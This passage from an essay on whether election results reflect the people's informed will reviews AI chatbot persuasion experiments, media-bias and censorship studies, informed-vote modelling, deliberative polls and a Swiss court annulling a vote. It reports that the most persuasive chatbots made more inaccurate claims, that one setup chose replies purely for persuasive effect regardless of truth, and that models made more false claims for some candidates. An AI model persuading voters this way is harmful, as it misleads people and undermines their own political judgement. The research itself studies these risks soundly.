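Timing also explains part of the tenfold difference between the two methods. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, but about three-quarters of the people with the slanted chatbot had given it no chance to persuade them in the day before the final survey. Among those who had, the effect was 0.099, nearly three times the average. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as cause and effect, because people's own behaviour determined who was in that group.

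### When people agree to a political conversation

Most other experiments on AI persuasion resemble the single open conversation. Hause Lin and colleagues published the best-known one in *Nature* in 2025. Before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The chatbot's candidate gained about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100 (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes, which Bailey and Torres (2025) put at roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements in the previous two presidential elections. The 3.9 points are a shift on the scale, not the percentage of people who changed their vote, and someone who moves from 10 to 14 is still a firm Trump supporter.

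Lin's team repeated the experiment before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where the average shift was about ten points. In a smaller experiment in Massachusetts, people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and Smithsonian Magazine reports a shift of roughly 10 to 14 points. That vote is more like the quarry vote than a presidential election is, because many people had probably given the question little thought and they weren't choosing between party candidates.

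Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran much larger experiments with 76,977 people in Britain, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. They randomly varied the chatbot's instructions to find out what makes it persuasive. Telling it to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving people by 10.6 points out of 100. Telling it simply to be as persuasive as possible moved them by 8.3 points, and telling it to appeal to their moral values moved them less. Giving the chatbot personal information about the user added less than half a point, although many people fear that AI will influence politics mainly through tailored messages.

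Facts also explain why AI models can beat skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The debaters, four of them world champions, studied the issues in advance and could win cash prizes, but the AI models still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more. The models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited an AI model to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

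Changing someone's opinion may not change what she does, including how she votes. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, used chatbots to persuade people in Britain to sign real petitions. This raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in another, but the chatbots that changed opinions most did not win the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while most of the extra signatures came from people who already did. If voting works in the same way, a chatbot might affect an election mainly through turnout, as SCL tried to do in Trinidad and Tobago, and a survey of opinions would miss the effect.

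### The accuracy of the most persuasive messages

In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 factual claims and rated 81 per cent of them accurate. The most persuasive chatbots were less accurate. When the researchers told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to rely on facts and evidence, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by about 16 points and make 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 per cent of them inaccurate.

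Falsehood seems to be a by-product of this method, not the reason it works. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. David Rand, who worked on both the *Nature* and the *Science* experiments, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". The false claims more likely arise because a chatbot that needs 22 facts in nine minutes runs short of good ones.

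Audiences can't be relied on to notice false claims. In the experiments with debaters, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relationship with whether people felt that their partner had made things up. False claims may also be more common on one side. Vargiu and Nai report that, across countries and models, Lin's chatbots made substantially more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-leaning candidates, even though they were instructed to stick to facts.

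### How long the effects last

Several teams questioned people again later. The table shows how much of the original effect remained.

| What people experienced | Time before the later survey | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with hidden instructions to favour social media (Velez and colleagues) | Three weeks | About 60% |
| Conversation about a presidential candidate (Lin and colleagues) | One month | About a third |
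| Conversation with GPT-4o about a political issue (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | One month | 36–42% |
| Conversation with an AI model about a political issue (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | Five to ten months | 14% |
| Conversation with a human persuader in the same experiments | Five to ten months | 5%, too little to distinguish from zero |

If the effect of the open conversation about basic income faded as much as that of the AI conversations in the fourth row, it would fall from 0.36 to about 0.05 standard deviations, not far above the 0.034 effect of the hidden instructions. A campaign relying on such conversations would then have to hold them shortly before the vote or keep repeating them.

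### Why ordinary campaigning moves so few votes

Human campaigners have the same difficulty. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined the results of 40 field experiments on contact with voters and added nine new ones. In both sets, the average effect on people's choice of candidate in a general election was zero. According to Mother Jones, advertising a few months before an election looked promising, but the effect had worn off by election day.

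An average effect of zero can hide some voters who do respond. Working America, a campaigning group, ran early experiments to find out which voters it could persuade, and those voters stayed persuadable until election day. The Scholars Strategy Network (2017) reports that in one state, choosing whom to visit this way gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than choosing from polls, experience and intuition.

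These field experiments measure the effect of one more visit or leaflet on people who have usually heard from both sides already, not what would happen if one side fell silent. This may be why campaign contact has so little effect on average, while a whole television channel, such as NTV in Russia in 1999, appears to have changed many votes.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), Kalla and other researchers used simulations to estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, including the cost of getting people to take part, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The $100 figure must assume campaigning that does better than the average effect of zero, at which no amount of spending would persuade anyone. The researchers concluded that chatbots did not yet pose a substantial threat, because it was hard to get many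 voters to discuss politics with them, but expected the risk to grow as more people used AI.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla also tested what happens when people hear what their usual channel leaves out. In 2020, they used data from internet-connected televisions to find people who watched a lot of Fox News and hardly any CNN, a rival channel much more critical of Trump. The 763 people in the experiment usually watched about 14 hours of Fox News a week, according to Fortune (2022), and 92 per cent of the sample called themselves Republicans, according to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022).

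All the participants had said that they would watch CNN for money. The researchers randomly chose just over 300 of them and paid them $15 an hour to watch it for four weeks in September 2020, typically for seven hours a week. Broockman and Kalla explain in an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that they paid only people who passed short quizzes about the programmes. On average, viewers answered 12.4 of the 15 questions correctly.

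The two channels reported different facts. For example, CNN gave far more attention to Trump's failures over Covid-19, while Fox News gave more to the agreements that Trump's government helped arrange between Israel and two Gulf states. Broockman and Kalla call this "partisan coverage filtering". It closely resembles what the quarry owners did with their study.

Watching CNN changed what people believed. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, those who had watched it were 6 points more likely to think that other countries had controlled the pandemic better, 6 points less likely to think that Joe Biden would end police funding, and 7 points more likely to support voting by post. Their rating of Trump fell by about 3 points. They did not change party, and the researchers found no effect on how they voted in the presidential election.

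Correcting their beliefs did not change their votes, as with the 35 quarry residents who believed the water was safe but voted no anyway. However, the experiment had so few people that it could have missed a shift of one or two percentage points, which is enough to decide a close election.

The experiment did not isolate the effect of one channel's omissions. CNN left things out too, and its new viewers learned less of what Fox News covered. As Truth or Fiction points out, the researchers also did not tell these viewers to stop watching Fox News. The experiment therefore shows that selective coverage affects what people believe, but it does not show how they would vote if they had all the relevant facts.

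The viewers also became more doubtful that Fox News would report anything bad that Trump did. Yet after the payments ended, most of them went back to watching it, and many of the effects seem to have faded. Some may have decided that they preferred a friendly channel even though it left things out, which would make its influence partly their own choice. Others may just have gone back out of habit.

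### Uncensored internet access in Beijing

The American viewers could have changed channel at any time, but Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, studied people whose government blocked the alternatives. Between 2015 and 2017, they gave some university students in Beijing free software to bypass China's internet censorship and left others with the censored internet. They also encouraged some of the students with the software to visit blocked Western news sites for four months. SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors* puts the sample at 1,400.

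Free access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive news. Students who also received encouragement did read it, and they kept reading after the encouragement ended. They came to know more about current events, trusted the government less, and were more pessimistic about the economy and more likely to plan to leave China. Lantern, which makes software for getting round censorship, summarises the overall change as moving the median student from the 47th to the 56th percentile across everything the researchers measured. Students passed on some of what they learned, but this had only a small effect.

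This suggests that the simplest remedy in the quarry town, making the study available, might not have been enough. If the library had put a copy on its shelves, few residents might have read it, and those who did might not have told many others. The Beijing students were at first as indifferent to political news as Schumpeter would have expected, but four months of encouragement gave some of them a lasting interest in it. Their earlier indifference may have resulted from censorship, since people who have never seen a source cannot easily judge what they are missing.

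It is therefore hard to say what these students would have believed without interference. Removing the block changed their beliefs little. Adding encouragement did change them, but encouragement is also a form of influence. Still, the encouragement gave the students something to judge for themselves, and they kept reading when nobody was prompting them, which is good evidence that the interest had become their own.

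### Information gerrymandering

A few people can also steer a group by arranging who hears from whom, without hiding facts or arguing for anything. Alexander Stewart and colleagues demonstrated this in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, published in *Nature* in 2019. They assigned players to two parties and let each player see how certain others intended to vote. Players earned most if their own party won by a clear margin, less if the other party did, and nothing if the vote was deadlocked. A player who thought her party was losing therefore had a reason to switch her vote.

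The way voters are grouped can decide the result. Suppose nine Yellow and nine Purple voters are split into three groups of six. Each voter sees only how her own group intends to vote, and switches if most of the group, counting herself, supports the other side.

| | Even groups | Gerrymandered groups |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 3 Yellow, 3 Purple | 4 Yellow, 2 Purple |
| Group 2 | 3 Yellow, 3 Purple | 4 Yellow, 2 Purple |
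| Group 3 | 3 Yellow, 3 Purple | 1 Yellow, 5 Purple |
| Final vote | 9–9 | 12–6 to Yellow |

In the even groups, nobody sees a majority against her, so nobody switches. In the gerrymandered groups, four Purple voters switch in the first two groups, and only one Yellow voter switches in the third. The parties are the same size, and every voter sees five other people. Purple loses because most of its supporters are in one group, where they have only one person to win over.

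Committed partisans can produce the same effect. If someone adds a fake Yellow supporter to each of two evenly split groups, and these supporters never switch, all six Purple voters in those groups see a majority against them. The real vote then goes from 9–9 to 15–3, although neither fake supporter has a vote. Stewart and colleagues showed mathematically that a few well-placed "zealots" could tilt the result in this way, and they confirmed the effects of information gerrymandering in experiments with 2,520 people.

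The Purple voters are mistaken only about how common their opinion is, like the members of the assembly that voted down a clinic because of rumours. No player receives a false report about another player's intentions, and the Purple voters would have held out if they had seen the full totals.

The game also gives people an unusually strong reason to follow the crowd, because it pays them nothing if they deadlock. A quarry resident voting in secret loses nothing by being in the minority. The effect seems more likely where people need to coordinate, such as when supporters of several opposition parties must agree on one candidate. *When Networks Mislead* (2025) argues that the structure of communication networks may now matter more to elections than the characteristics of individual voters, but says researchers still lack clear evidence on which network features make a group's decisions more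 or less accurate.

### From a paid conversation to a real campaign

The chatbot experiments measure how a conversation affects people who have agreed to take part. The effect on an election would also depend on how many voters had such conversations and how much of the effect lasted until polling day.

Suppose that, in an electorate of a million, 50,000 opponents of a proposal each have an open conversation with a chatbot like the one about basic income, and 21 per cent change sides. If they vote the same day, the proposal gains 10,500 votes, enough to overturn a lead of 2 percentage points. If they vote a month later and a third of the effect remains, it gains 3,500. If 14 per cent of the effect remains, it gains about 1,500, which would still overturn a lead of a quarter of a point.

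The 50,000 is the least certain number here. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, for the last week of September 2026, a few weeks before the US midterm elections. Only about 0.5 per cent of American conversations with Claude, or one in 200, concerned elections or voting, though a frequent user might have 200 conversations within a few months. The people who raise politics with a chatbot are also likely to be those who follow politics most closely, and they tend to be the hardest to persuade.

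Experiments that pay people to take part therefore exaggerate how many voters a campaign would reach. But they may understate the effect of controlling the news, because participants still had neighbours, newspapers and websites that could contradict what they had heard. If everyone around a voter has heard the same story, she is less likely to discover that it is wrong, though she may also come to distrust the source, as many Hungarians did.

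### Whether accurate facts can manipulate

Nature Asia (2025) notes that the people in Lin's experiments knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. Most of the chatbot's claims were accurate. If an accurate claim gave a voter a good reason to change her mind, her vote was as much her own as if she had read the same fact in a good newspaper.

But it matters how the facts persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why more claims have more effect. Each claim may add a little to the case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument a particular person cares about. In either case, people are responding to the facts as reasons. But people may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. A list of accurate but trivial facts would then work almost as well, like the four commissioned reports that the quarry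 owners could have printed beside the study. The experiments do not show which explanation is right.

A chatbot's design can also make it manipulative on some definitions. In part of the 2025 research, an AI model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the user's opinion most. The selection took no account of whether a reply was true or gave the user a good reason. Klenk could reasonably describe this indifference as manipulation even if every sentence were accurate. The user, like the insincere environmentalist's voters, might still end up with good reasons for her vote.

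An accurate chatbot can also leave out the best facts on the other side, as the quarry owners' newspaper did. A better test of whether a new opinion is someone's own is whether she keeps it after hearing the strongest accurate case against it. The chatbot experiments did not include this test. The Fox News study came closer, because its viewers went back to a channel that presented the other side, and many of their new opinions faded. But they may have forgotten what they had seen on CNN rather than been persuaded by the other side, and a survey taken months later could not easily show which had happened.

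## Estimates of how an informed electorate would have voted

Experiments can show whether particular people change their minds when they learn more, but to judge an election we would need to know how the whole electorate would have voted if informed. One test of authenticity counts a result as the people's own decision if it matches the majority decision an informed electorate would have made. Some researchers estimate that decision from surveys, while others inform a small sample of voters and question them again.

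### Why the test appeals to philosophers

Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen (2023), in *As We Like It*, imagine a voter who cares deeply about the environment and must choose between two policies that differ only in their environmental effects. Policy A would be disastrous for the environment and policy B would be good for it, but she mixes them up and chooses A. When she discovers her mistake, she will probably deny that she ever wanted A. Robert Goodin wrote in 1995 that, in cases like this, we serve a person's real preferences only by "censoring the misleading indication of his preferences" that his choice gives.

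Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen argue that the will of the people is whatever a majority would prefer if its false beliefs on relevant matters were corrected. They also argue that following that preference is fairer than taking votes at face value. Better-off people tend to know more about politics, so their votes match their aims more often, and a government that simply follows the votes will tend to favour them.

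The test also has practical advantages. It can detect concealment as well as lies, and it does not require proof of what a newspaper owner intended. But because it ignores intent, it cannot distinguish a study that was deliberately hidden from one that was lost.

Philosophers and political scientists set a high standard for "informed". For the political scientist Jane Mansbridge, quoted in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics*, being informed includes knowing what people would learn from living with the consequences of each option. No survey can measure that, so researchers have used much simpler measures, usually a short quiz.

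### Calculating an informed vote from a survey

The statistical method has four steps:

1. Ask a sample of people how they voted, and test their knowledge of politics with factual questions.
2. Estimate how a person's vote depends on her knowledge and on her background, such as her age, education and income.
3. Raise everyone's knowledge to the top score, leave their backgrounds alone, and predict how each of them would have voted.
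4. Compare the predicted result with the real one.

Suppose a town of 1,000 voters approves a bypass by 530 votes to 470. Half of the voters are graduates, and a quiz divides each half into well-informed and less informed people. The last column shows the result if everyone voted like the well-informed people with the same level of education.

| Group | Voters | Share in favour | Votes in favour | Predicted votes if all were well informed |
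|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates, well informed | 300 | 40% | 120 | 120 |
| Graduates, less informed | 200 | 50% | 100 | 80 |
| Non-graduates, well informed | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50 |
| Non-graduates, less informed | 400 | 65% | 260 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 53% | 530 | 450 |

The informed town would reject the bypass by 550 to 450. If only the well-informed voted, support would be 42.5 per cent rather than 45, because three-quarters of them are graduates. The method gives non-graduates their full weight, and it changes their vote most. Their support falls from 62 per cent to 50, while graduates' support falls from 44 to 40.

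Real studies adjust for many characteristics at once, so they use a formula instead of a table, but the reasoning is the same.

### What the estimates have found

The political scientist Larry Bartels applied the method in 1996 to the six American presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. Bartels writes in *The Irrational Electorate* that individual votes fell about halfway between what fully informed people would have chosen and what they would have chosen by tossing a coin. Many of these errors cancelled out, as Condorcet's theorem would lead us to expect, but not all. On average, the popular vote differed by three percentage points from what it would have been with fully informed voters. Incumbent presidents and parties did substantially better than they would have with informed voters, and Democrats did slightly better.

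Richard Lau and David Redlawsk applied a less demanding test to the same elections and got a more encouraging result. They took each voter's party loyalty, policy views and opinion of the candidates' performance as given, even where these might have come from mistakes. By this test, about 70 per cent of voters chose the candidate who suited them best.

In *Information Effects in Collective Preferences* (1998), Althaus applied the method to policy opinions in the American election surveys of 1988 and 1992. He found that surveys can seriously misrepresent what an informed public would think, making opinion look too progressive on some issues and too conservative on others. This happens partly because people know little on average and partly because knowledge is unevenly spread, as with the non-graduates in the bypass vote. Althaus developed the argument in a 2003 book.

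Studies in other countries have found effects of similar size. André Blais and colleagues estimated an average effect of 2.3 points per party across six Canadian elections, and Henrik Oscarsson estimated that informed voters would have given right-wing parties in Sweden an average of 2.7 points more. Informed voting would probably have changed the outcome of one of the six Canadian elections and two of the six Swedish ones, according to *Modeling information effects in R with the informationeffects package*. The estimates do not consistently favour the left or the right.

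The largest estimated effect is for the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which 51.9 per cent of voters chose to leave the European Union. Ahlstrom-Vij and Allen used a 2017 survey of 2,067 people that included six questions about politics. About a quarter of the sample reached the top score. They estimate that if everyone had done so, the Leave vote would have fallen to 41.3 per cent, or to 42.2 per cent after also adjusting for party support. They prefer the lower figure because knowledge may affect which party someone supports, in which case adjusting for party would hide part of the effect of knowledge on the vote.

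They call an effect substantial if it exceeds about three points, since other studies have found effects of roughly that size. This threshold is sensible for comparing elections but doesn't work well for judging a particular one, because the effect needed to change a result depends on the margin. A two-point effect would have been enough to reverse the Brexit result, while a ten-point effect would not change the outcome of many landslides.

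### What the calculations can miss

People who know a lot about politics may differ from less informed people in ways that a survey does not record. Someone who enjoys foreign travel, for example, might follow international news more closely and also feel warmer towards the European Union. The method would then attribute her vote to her knowledge, even though it came from her feelings about the EU.

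If such differences explained 80 per cent of the 10.6-point effect estimated for Brexit, the remaining 2.1 points would still have brought Leave down to 49.8 per cent. So even if the estimate is badly exaggerated, an informed electorate could still have chosen Remain. But nobody knows whether these differences explain 90 per cent of the effect, or all of it, in which case Leave would still have won.

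There is some reason to doubt the estimate, because the six questions tested general political knowledge, not knowledge of what leaving would involve. *Leave and Remain voters’ knowledge of the EU after the referendum* tested people on the European Union and found no average difference between the two sides, even after adjusting for background. If learning about the EU had turned people against leaving, we would expect Remain voters to have known more about it. Each side also did better on facts that suited it, which suggests that people sometimes learn facts because of how they vote, rather than the reverse.

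That finding doesn't rule out misinformation in the referendum. The same researchers' *Are Leave Voters Less Knowledgeable About The EU Than Remain Voters?* (What UK Thinks, 2018) warns that both sides may have been badly informed, and that false claims could still have decided the result. It also mentions another study, in which Leave voters were less accurate than Remain voters on most of the subjects covered.

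In *Political Knowledge*, Ahlstrom-Vij argues that standard quizzes measure political knowledge, which he treats as a resource that helps people connect their basic goals with policies that would achieve them. This is plausible for ordinary ignorance, since somebody who can name the parties' leaders probably also knows more about their policies. It is much less plausible for deception, which can also affect knowledgeable people. In a 1988 survey, most strong Democrats said that inflation had got worse under Ronald Reagan, although it had fallen from 13.5 to 4.1 per cent. Bartels notes that such mistakes are often most common among people who are generally well informed, perhaps because they pay the most attention to what their own party tells them. Estimates that simulate a top score for every voter could therefore make some voters more misled.

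The method can fail badly in the quarry town. Suppose researchers test residents on who the mayor is and how the council works. The residents who score highest still have not seen the hidden study, so the researchers have no evidence that residents who had seen it would vote differently.

Now suppose the researchers ask about the study itself. Only the ten owners of the newspaper know about it, and all ten voted for the quarry. If the researchers assume that an informed electorate would vote as these ten did, they will predict a result of 100 to 0 in favour, when the true informed result is 90 to 10 against. Adjusting for who owns the newspaper would not correct the error, because no resident outside that group is informed. The method depends on some people having found out the truth, so it works worst when concealment is complete.

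### Deliberative polls

James Fishkin's method, the deliberative poll, informs participants as part of the study, so they do not need to be informed at the start. Researchers question a random sample of the public, bring them together for a long weekend, and then repeat the questions. Participants receive briefing material with arguments on both sides, discuss it in small groups with a moderator, and question experts who disagree with one another. A control group answers the same questions without attending, so that researchers can separate the effect of the weekend from the effect of the news. Fishkin's laboratory at Stanford and its partners have used this format more than 160 times.

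In September 2019, 523 American voters met in Dallas to discuss 47 proposals on the economy, immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2024) compared them with a control group of 844. Republicans and Democrats had started at opposite extremes on 26 of the proposals. The two parties' average opinions moved significantly closer together on 20 of these, while opinions in the control group hardly changed. Among the participants, support within one party changed by 40 percentage points in a few cases.

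A smaller poll in June 2025 brought 175 Pennsylvania voters to Philadelphia, with another 502 in the control group. The table shows some of the larger changes among participants, as reported in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* (2025).

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Give Taiwan military support if China invades | 35% | 69% |
| Issue more visas to low-skilled workers | 25% | 50% |
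| Make public colleges and universities free | 60% | 46% |
| Pay grants to community land trusts for affordable housing | 66% | 44% |
| Raise defence spending by 5 per cent a year | 44% | 29% |

With so few participants, small changes could easily be due to chance. Even the rise in support for wider access to school vouchers, from 29 to 40 per cent, was not statistically significant. The changes on Taiwan and land trusts are much too large to dismiss as chance.

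It is harder to say whether the results show what informed Pennsylvanians want. Participants became twice as willing to defend Taiwan but less willing to pay for more defence. They may have concluded that America's forces were already strong enough, an argument they discussed. Or they may have judged each proposal separately, as people do in ordinary polls, without considering how the two fitted together.

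A deliberative poll also does not isolate the effect of information. Participants spend days with strangers whose lives differ from theirs, and may come to care about things they had ignored. This change could be an improvement, but the informed majority decision is supposed to keep people's basic aims the same.

### Who chooses the material

Somebody has to decide what participants read, which experts they meet and which proposals they discuss. In 2019, a committee of advisers with different political views checked the briefing material for balance and accuracy. This gives each side a chance to remove the other's errors, but it works less well when neither side knows a relevant fact. For example, the advisers in the quarry town could not have asked for a study they had never heard of.

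Balance can also conflict with accuracy. If the owners had published their four commissioned reports alongside the study, a committee might have given each side two pages, and participants would have concluded that the experts disagreed.

The choice of topics can also affect the result. Participants in 2019 moved to the right on the economy and to the left on the other four subjects, and Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that deliberation can move people either way depending on the issues selected. An organiser could therefore influence the overall direction without including false statements in the briefing.

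Ahissar doubts that small deliberating assemblies are better than the alternatives at finding what serves the majority's interests or values. She concludes that they have no clear advantage, whether each participant pursues her own interests or tries to judge what would be good for everyone. She also warns that various ways of informing people can be biased and make them less able to pursue their own goals.

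### Whether deliberation can undo manipulation

Fishkin sees deliberation as more than a way to measure opinion. In a passage quoted by Noggle, he argues that if the public can form a meaningful will, manipulation is objectionable because it distorts that will for political advantage. Deliberation should help because it gives people time, opposing arguments and a reason to pay attention, which ordinary campaigns do not. Fishkin and colleagues accept that Schumpeter and his successors are partly right about how people vote now, but attribute this more to people's circumstances than to their abilities.

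Assaf Sharon doubts this, because people may arrive with manufactured opinions, and discussion gives manipulators another opportunity. The worry about discussion is more convincing against open public debate than against a well-run deliberative poll. If the organisers choose participants at random, a campaign cannot pack the meeting, and its opponents can reply to its claims. In the quarry town, a participant might also have asked the owners whether anyone had tested the water. The owners would then have had to reveal the study or lie about it, and a lie is much easier to expose later than silence. But a dishonest organiser could do more damage than a dishonest speaker, since participants trust the organiser's briefing.

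How far people can move away from their earlier beliefs depends on what the manipulator changed. The large shifts in Dallas are evidence that even strongly partisan opinions can change when people hear the other side. False beliefs about a quarry's effects should be at least as easy to correct, if the facts are available. Changed aims are likely to be harder to reverse. If ten years of stories about the town's mining past have left 65 of its 100 residents wanting the quarry, a random group of 13 will contain about eight of them. They will argue sincerely for the quarry, and the group may well end up more in favour of it than before.

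Noggle suggests that stricter rules for discussion might help. If participants had to look for the truth instead of trying to win, as Keith Dowding's conditions for honest persuasion require, they might see through manipulation that happened before the discussion. But fewer people can follow stricter rules, and a discussion limited to careful reasoners is no longer a discussion among the public.

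The effects of deliberation may also fade. Ten months after the Dallas weekend, participants' policy opinions had moved most of the way back, and the lasting effects seemed to disappear when participants were compared with the control group. Fishkin and colleagues reply that a consultation needs to record only what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is reasonable for advising a government, but it does not help voters who face a misleading campaign a year later. Bruce Ackerman and Fishkin have proposed holding a mass deliberation across the country shortly before an election.

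The weekend of deliberation may have had a lasting effect on votes. In October 2020, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think that deliberation made people more engaged, so they followed the campaign more closely and learned more about politics on their own. They found no sign that differences in who dropped out of the two groups explained the gap.

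A gap of 24 points is surprisingly large after one weekend, especially since opinions on policy had largely reverted. The researchers also predicted participants' votes from their characteristics before the weekend, including their opinions of Trump and Biden. These predictions were close for most people and underestimated support for Biden mainly among those with policy views near the middle. The weekend may therefore have changed some votes, but it probably does not account for the whole gap.

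### The authority of a choice nobody made

If the statistical estimate for Brexit were perfect, an informed electorate would have voted to remain by 58.7 per cent to 41.3. Someone who agrees with Goodin about real preferences might then conclude that the British government should have followed that result instead of the actual one.

In *The Case for Modelled Democracy*, Ahlstrom-Vij looks for a response to public ignorance that avoids restricting the vote to competent people, because those who lost their votes could reasonably object. In a modelled democracy, everyone's views would still count, but the government would also use such estimates to consider what people would have wanted with more information. In Cardiff University's *How to vote well*, he suggests, more modestly, that voters use the models themselves. A voter could look up how an informed person like her would probably have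 voted and take this into account when choosing.

As advice, the estimate seems harmless enough, because the voter can ignore it. Acting on it without consulting her is quite different. If a friend with a nut allergy orders a dish without knowing that it contains nuts, you should tell her, and she will almost certainly change her order. But you can be more confident that she doesn't want that dish than about which one she would choose instead, and if there is time to tell her, you don't need to choose for her.

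It also matters that people actually decide. Even if pollsters could predict every vote perfectly, we would still want to hold elections, because voting gives people power over those who govern them as well as showing what they prefer. A correct prediction of the votes people are about to cast would not have the authority of an election, and it is hard to see why a prediction of how they would have voted in other circumstances should have more.

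Another danger is that using these estimates to make decisions would give power to the modellers. They choose the quiz, the characteristics to adjust for and the score that counts as informed, so a country that followed their estimates would depend on their goodwill.

The informed vote can therefore cast doubt on a result but cannot replace it. Good evidence that the quarry town would have voted 90 to 10 against the quarry if informed is a strong reason to doubt that the town chose the quarry, but it does not mean that the town chose to reject it, which it could do only in a new vote.

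## What courts have done when voters were misled

A few courts have had to decide whether the result of a vote should stand after voters received bad information. A court can annul the result, which normally leads to a new vote, but it cannot replace it with the decision that a majority would have made if informed.

### The Swiss vote on the marriage penalty

Swiss tax rates rise with income, so some married couples pay more than they would if they lived together unmarried. The Christian Democrats, a centrist party, launched a popular initiative (a proposed constitutional amendment that goes to a national vote) to end this "marriage penalty". The proposal also defined marriage as a union between a man and a woman.

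Before the vote in February 2016, the government's official booklet told voters that the penalty affected about 80,000 two-earner couples, as well as some pensioners. In June 2018, the government admitted that it had forgotten to count couples with children (Burger and Schaub 2019, *«Ohrfeige» für den Bundesrat*). The correct figure for two-earner couples was about 454,000. The estimate of 250,000 pensioner couples had been right, so the total was about 704,000 (Swiss Federal Supreme Court, *1C_315/2018* and seven joined cases).

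The initiative had failed by 1,664,224 votes to 1,609,152, according to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *147 I 206* (2020). A Swiss constitutional amendment needs a majority of both the voters and the cantons, six of which count as halves. This one had won the cantons by 16.5 to 6.5, so it failed only because it lost the popular vote.

The initiative lost by 55,072 votes. It would have passed if 27,537 people had voted yes instead of no, which is 0.84 per cent of everyone who voted yes or no and 1.7 per cent of those who voted no. The booklet had left out about 374,000 couples, or nearly 750,000 people. Some of them could not vote and others had voted yes anyway, but 27,537 is less than 4 per cent of all those people.

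There is also evidence that the wrong figure made little difference. The most common argument in the media was that the initiative discriminated against same-sex couples, and according to a survey taken after the vote, the initiative would probably have passed without its definition of marriage. Someone who voted no because of that definition would have no reason to disown her vote on learning the correct figure. But the same survey found broad agreement that the tax penalty should go. Some people must therefore have disliked both the penalty and the definition, and they might have voted yes if they had known that the penalty affected more than five times as many working couples as they had been told.

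### Why the Swiss court annulled the result

In April 2019, the Federal Supreme Court annulled the vote, the first time a Swiss national vote had been annulled. It relied on Article 34 of the constitution, which protects voters' freedom to form their own will and to express it in an undistorted vote.

This freedom places duties on public authorities. In *145 I 175* (2018), the Swiss Federal Supreme Court explained that officials need not be neutral and may recommend how to vote, but that the information they give must be objective, transparent and proportionate. They may not misdescribe what a proposal would do, misrepresent their opponents' arguments or withhold facts that are important for forming an opinion. Withholding such facts can therefore violate voters' freedom even if everything the authority publishes is true.

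In the marriage penalty case, the court considered how serious the breach was, how close the result was, and whether annulling it would undermine legal certainty, meaning people's ability to rely on settled law.

The breach was serious because the government had regularly used the figure of 80,000 without disclosing that it was an estimate from 2001. Burger and Schaub cite a report in the newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* that officials had a new estimate of 140,000 before the vote but did not publish it because they did not want new figures to cause uncertainty.

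On the closeness of the vote, the court held that a different result was more than theoretically possible, according to Année Politique Suisse's *Jahresrückblick 2019 Öffentliche Finanzen*. It did not claim to know that the initiative would have passed. The requirement of legal certainty was easy to meet because the no vote had left the law unchanged. If the initiative had passed and parliament had rewritten the tax code, the court would have had much more to undo.

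The complaint also came more than two years after the vote, long after the normal deadline. The court had ruled in an earlier case that such deadlines do not rule out a challenge when the irregularity comes to light only later. Without that exception, the law would offer no remedy when information was concealed well enough that nobody discovered it before the deadline.

The low figure seems unlikely to have been a plot against the initiative. The government had originally recommended that parliament support the initiative, and stopped arguing for it only after parliament recommended a no vote, when the law required it to stop. Forgetting the couples with children resembles losing the quarry study in the post, while holding back the figure of 140,000 is closer to what the quarry owners did. The difference would matter a great deal to Assaf Sharon, who objects to manufactured opinions. But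 the Swiss court could annul the vote without finding that anybody had tried to steer it. In that respect its approach is closer to that of Giavazzi, who thinks uninformed voters have not properly made a decision even if nobody deceived them.

### A breach that left the result standing

In June 2018, Swiss voters rejected the "sovereign money" initiative, which would have allowed only the National Bank to create money. One voter, Michael Derrer, complained that public bodies had misled people about it.

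One of his targets was a National Bank paper. It said that under the initiative the bank would issue new money free of debt, but did not mention that the initiative would also let the bank lend to commercial banks. The Federal Supreme Court thought the paper should ideally have mentioned this, but found it objective enough. The subject was so complex that an official explanation had to simplify it to be of any use to most voters.

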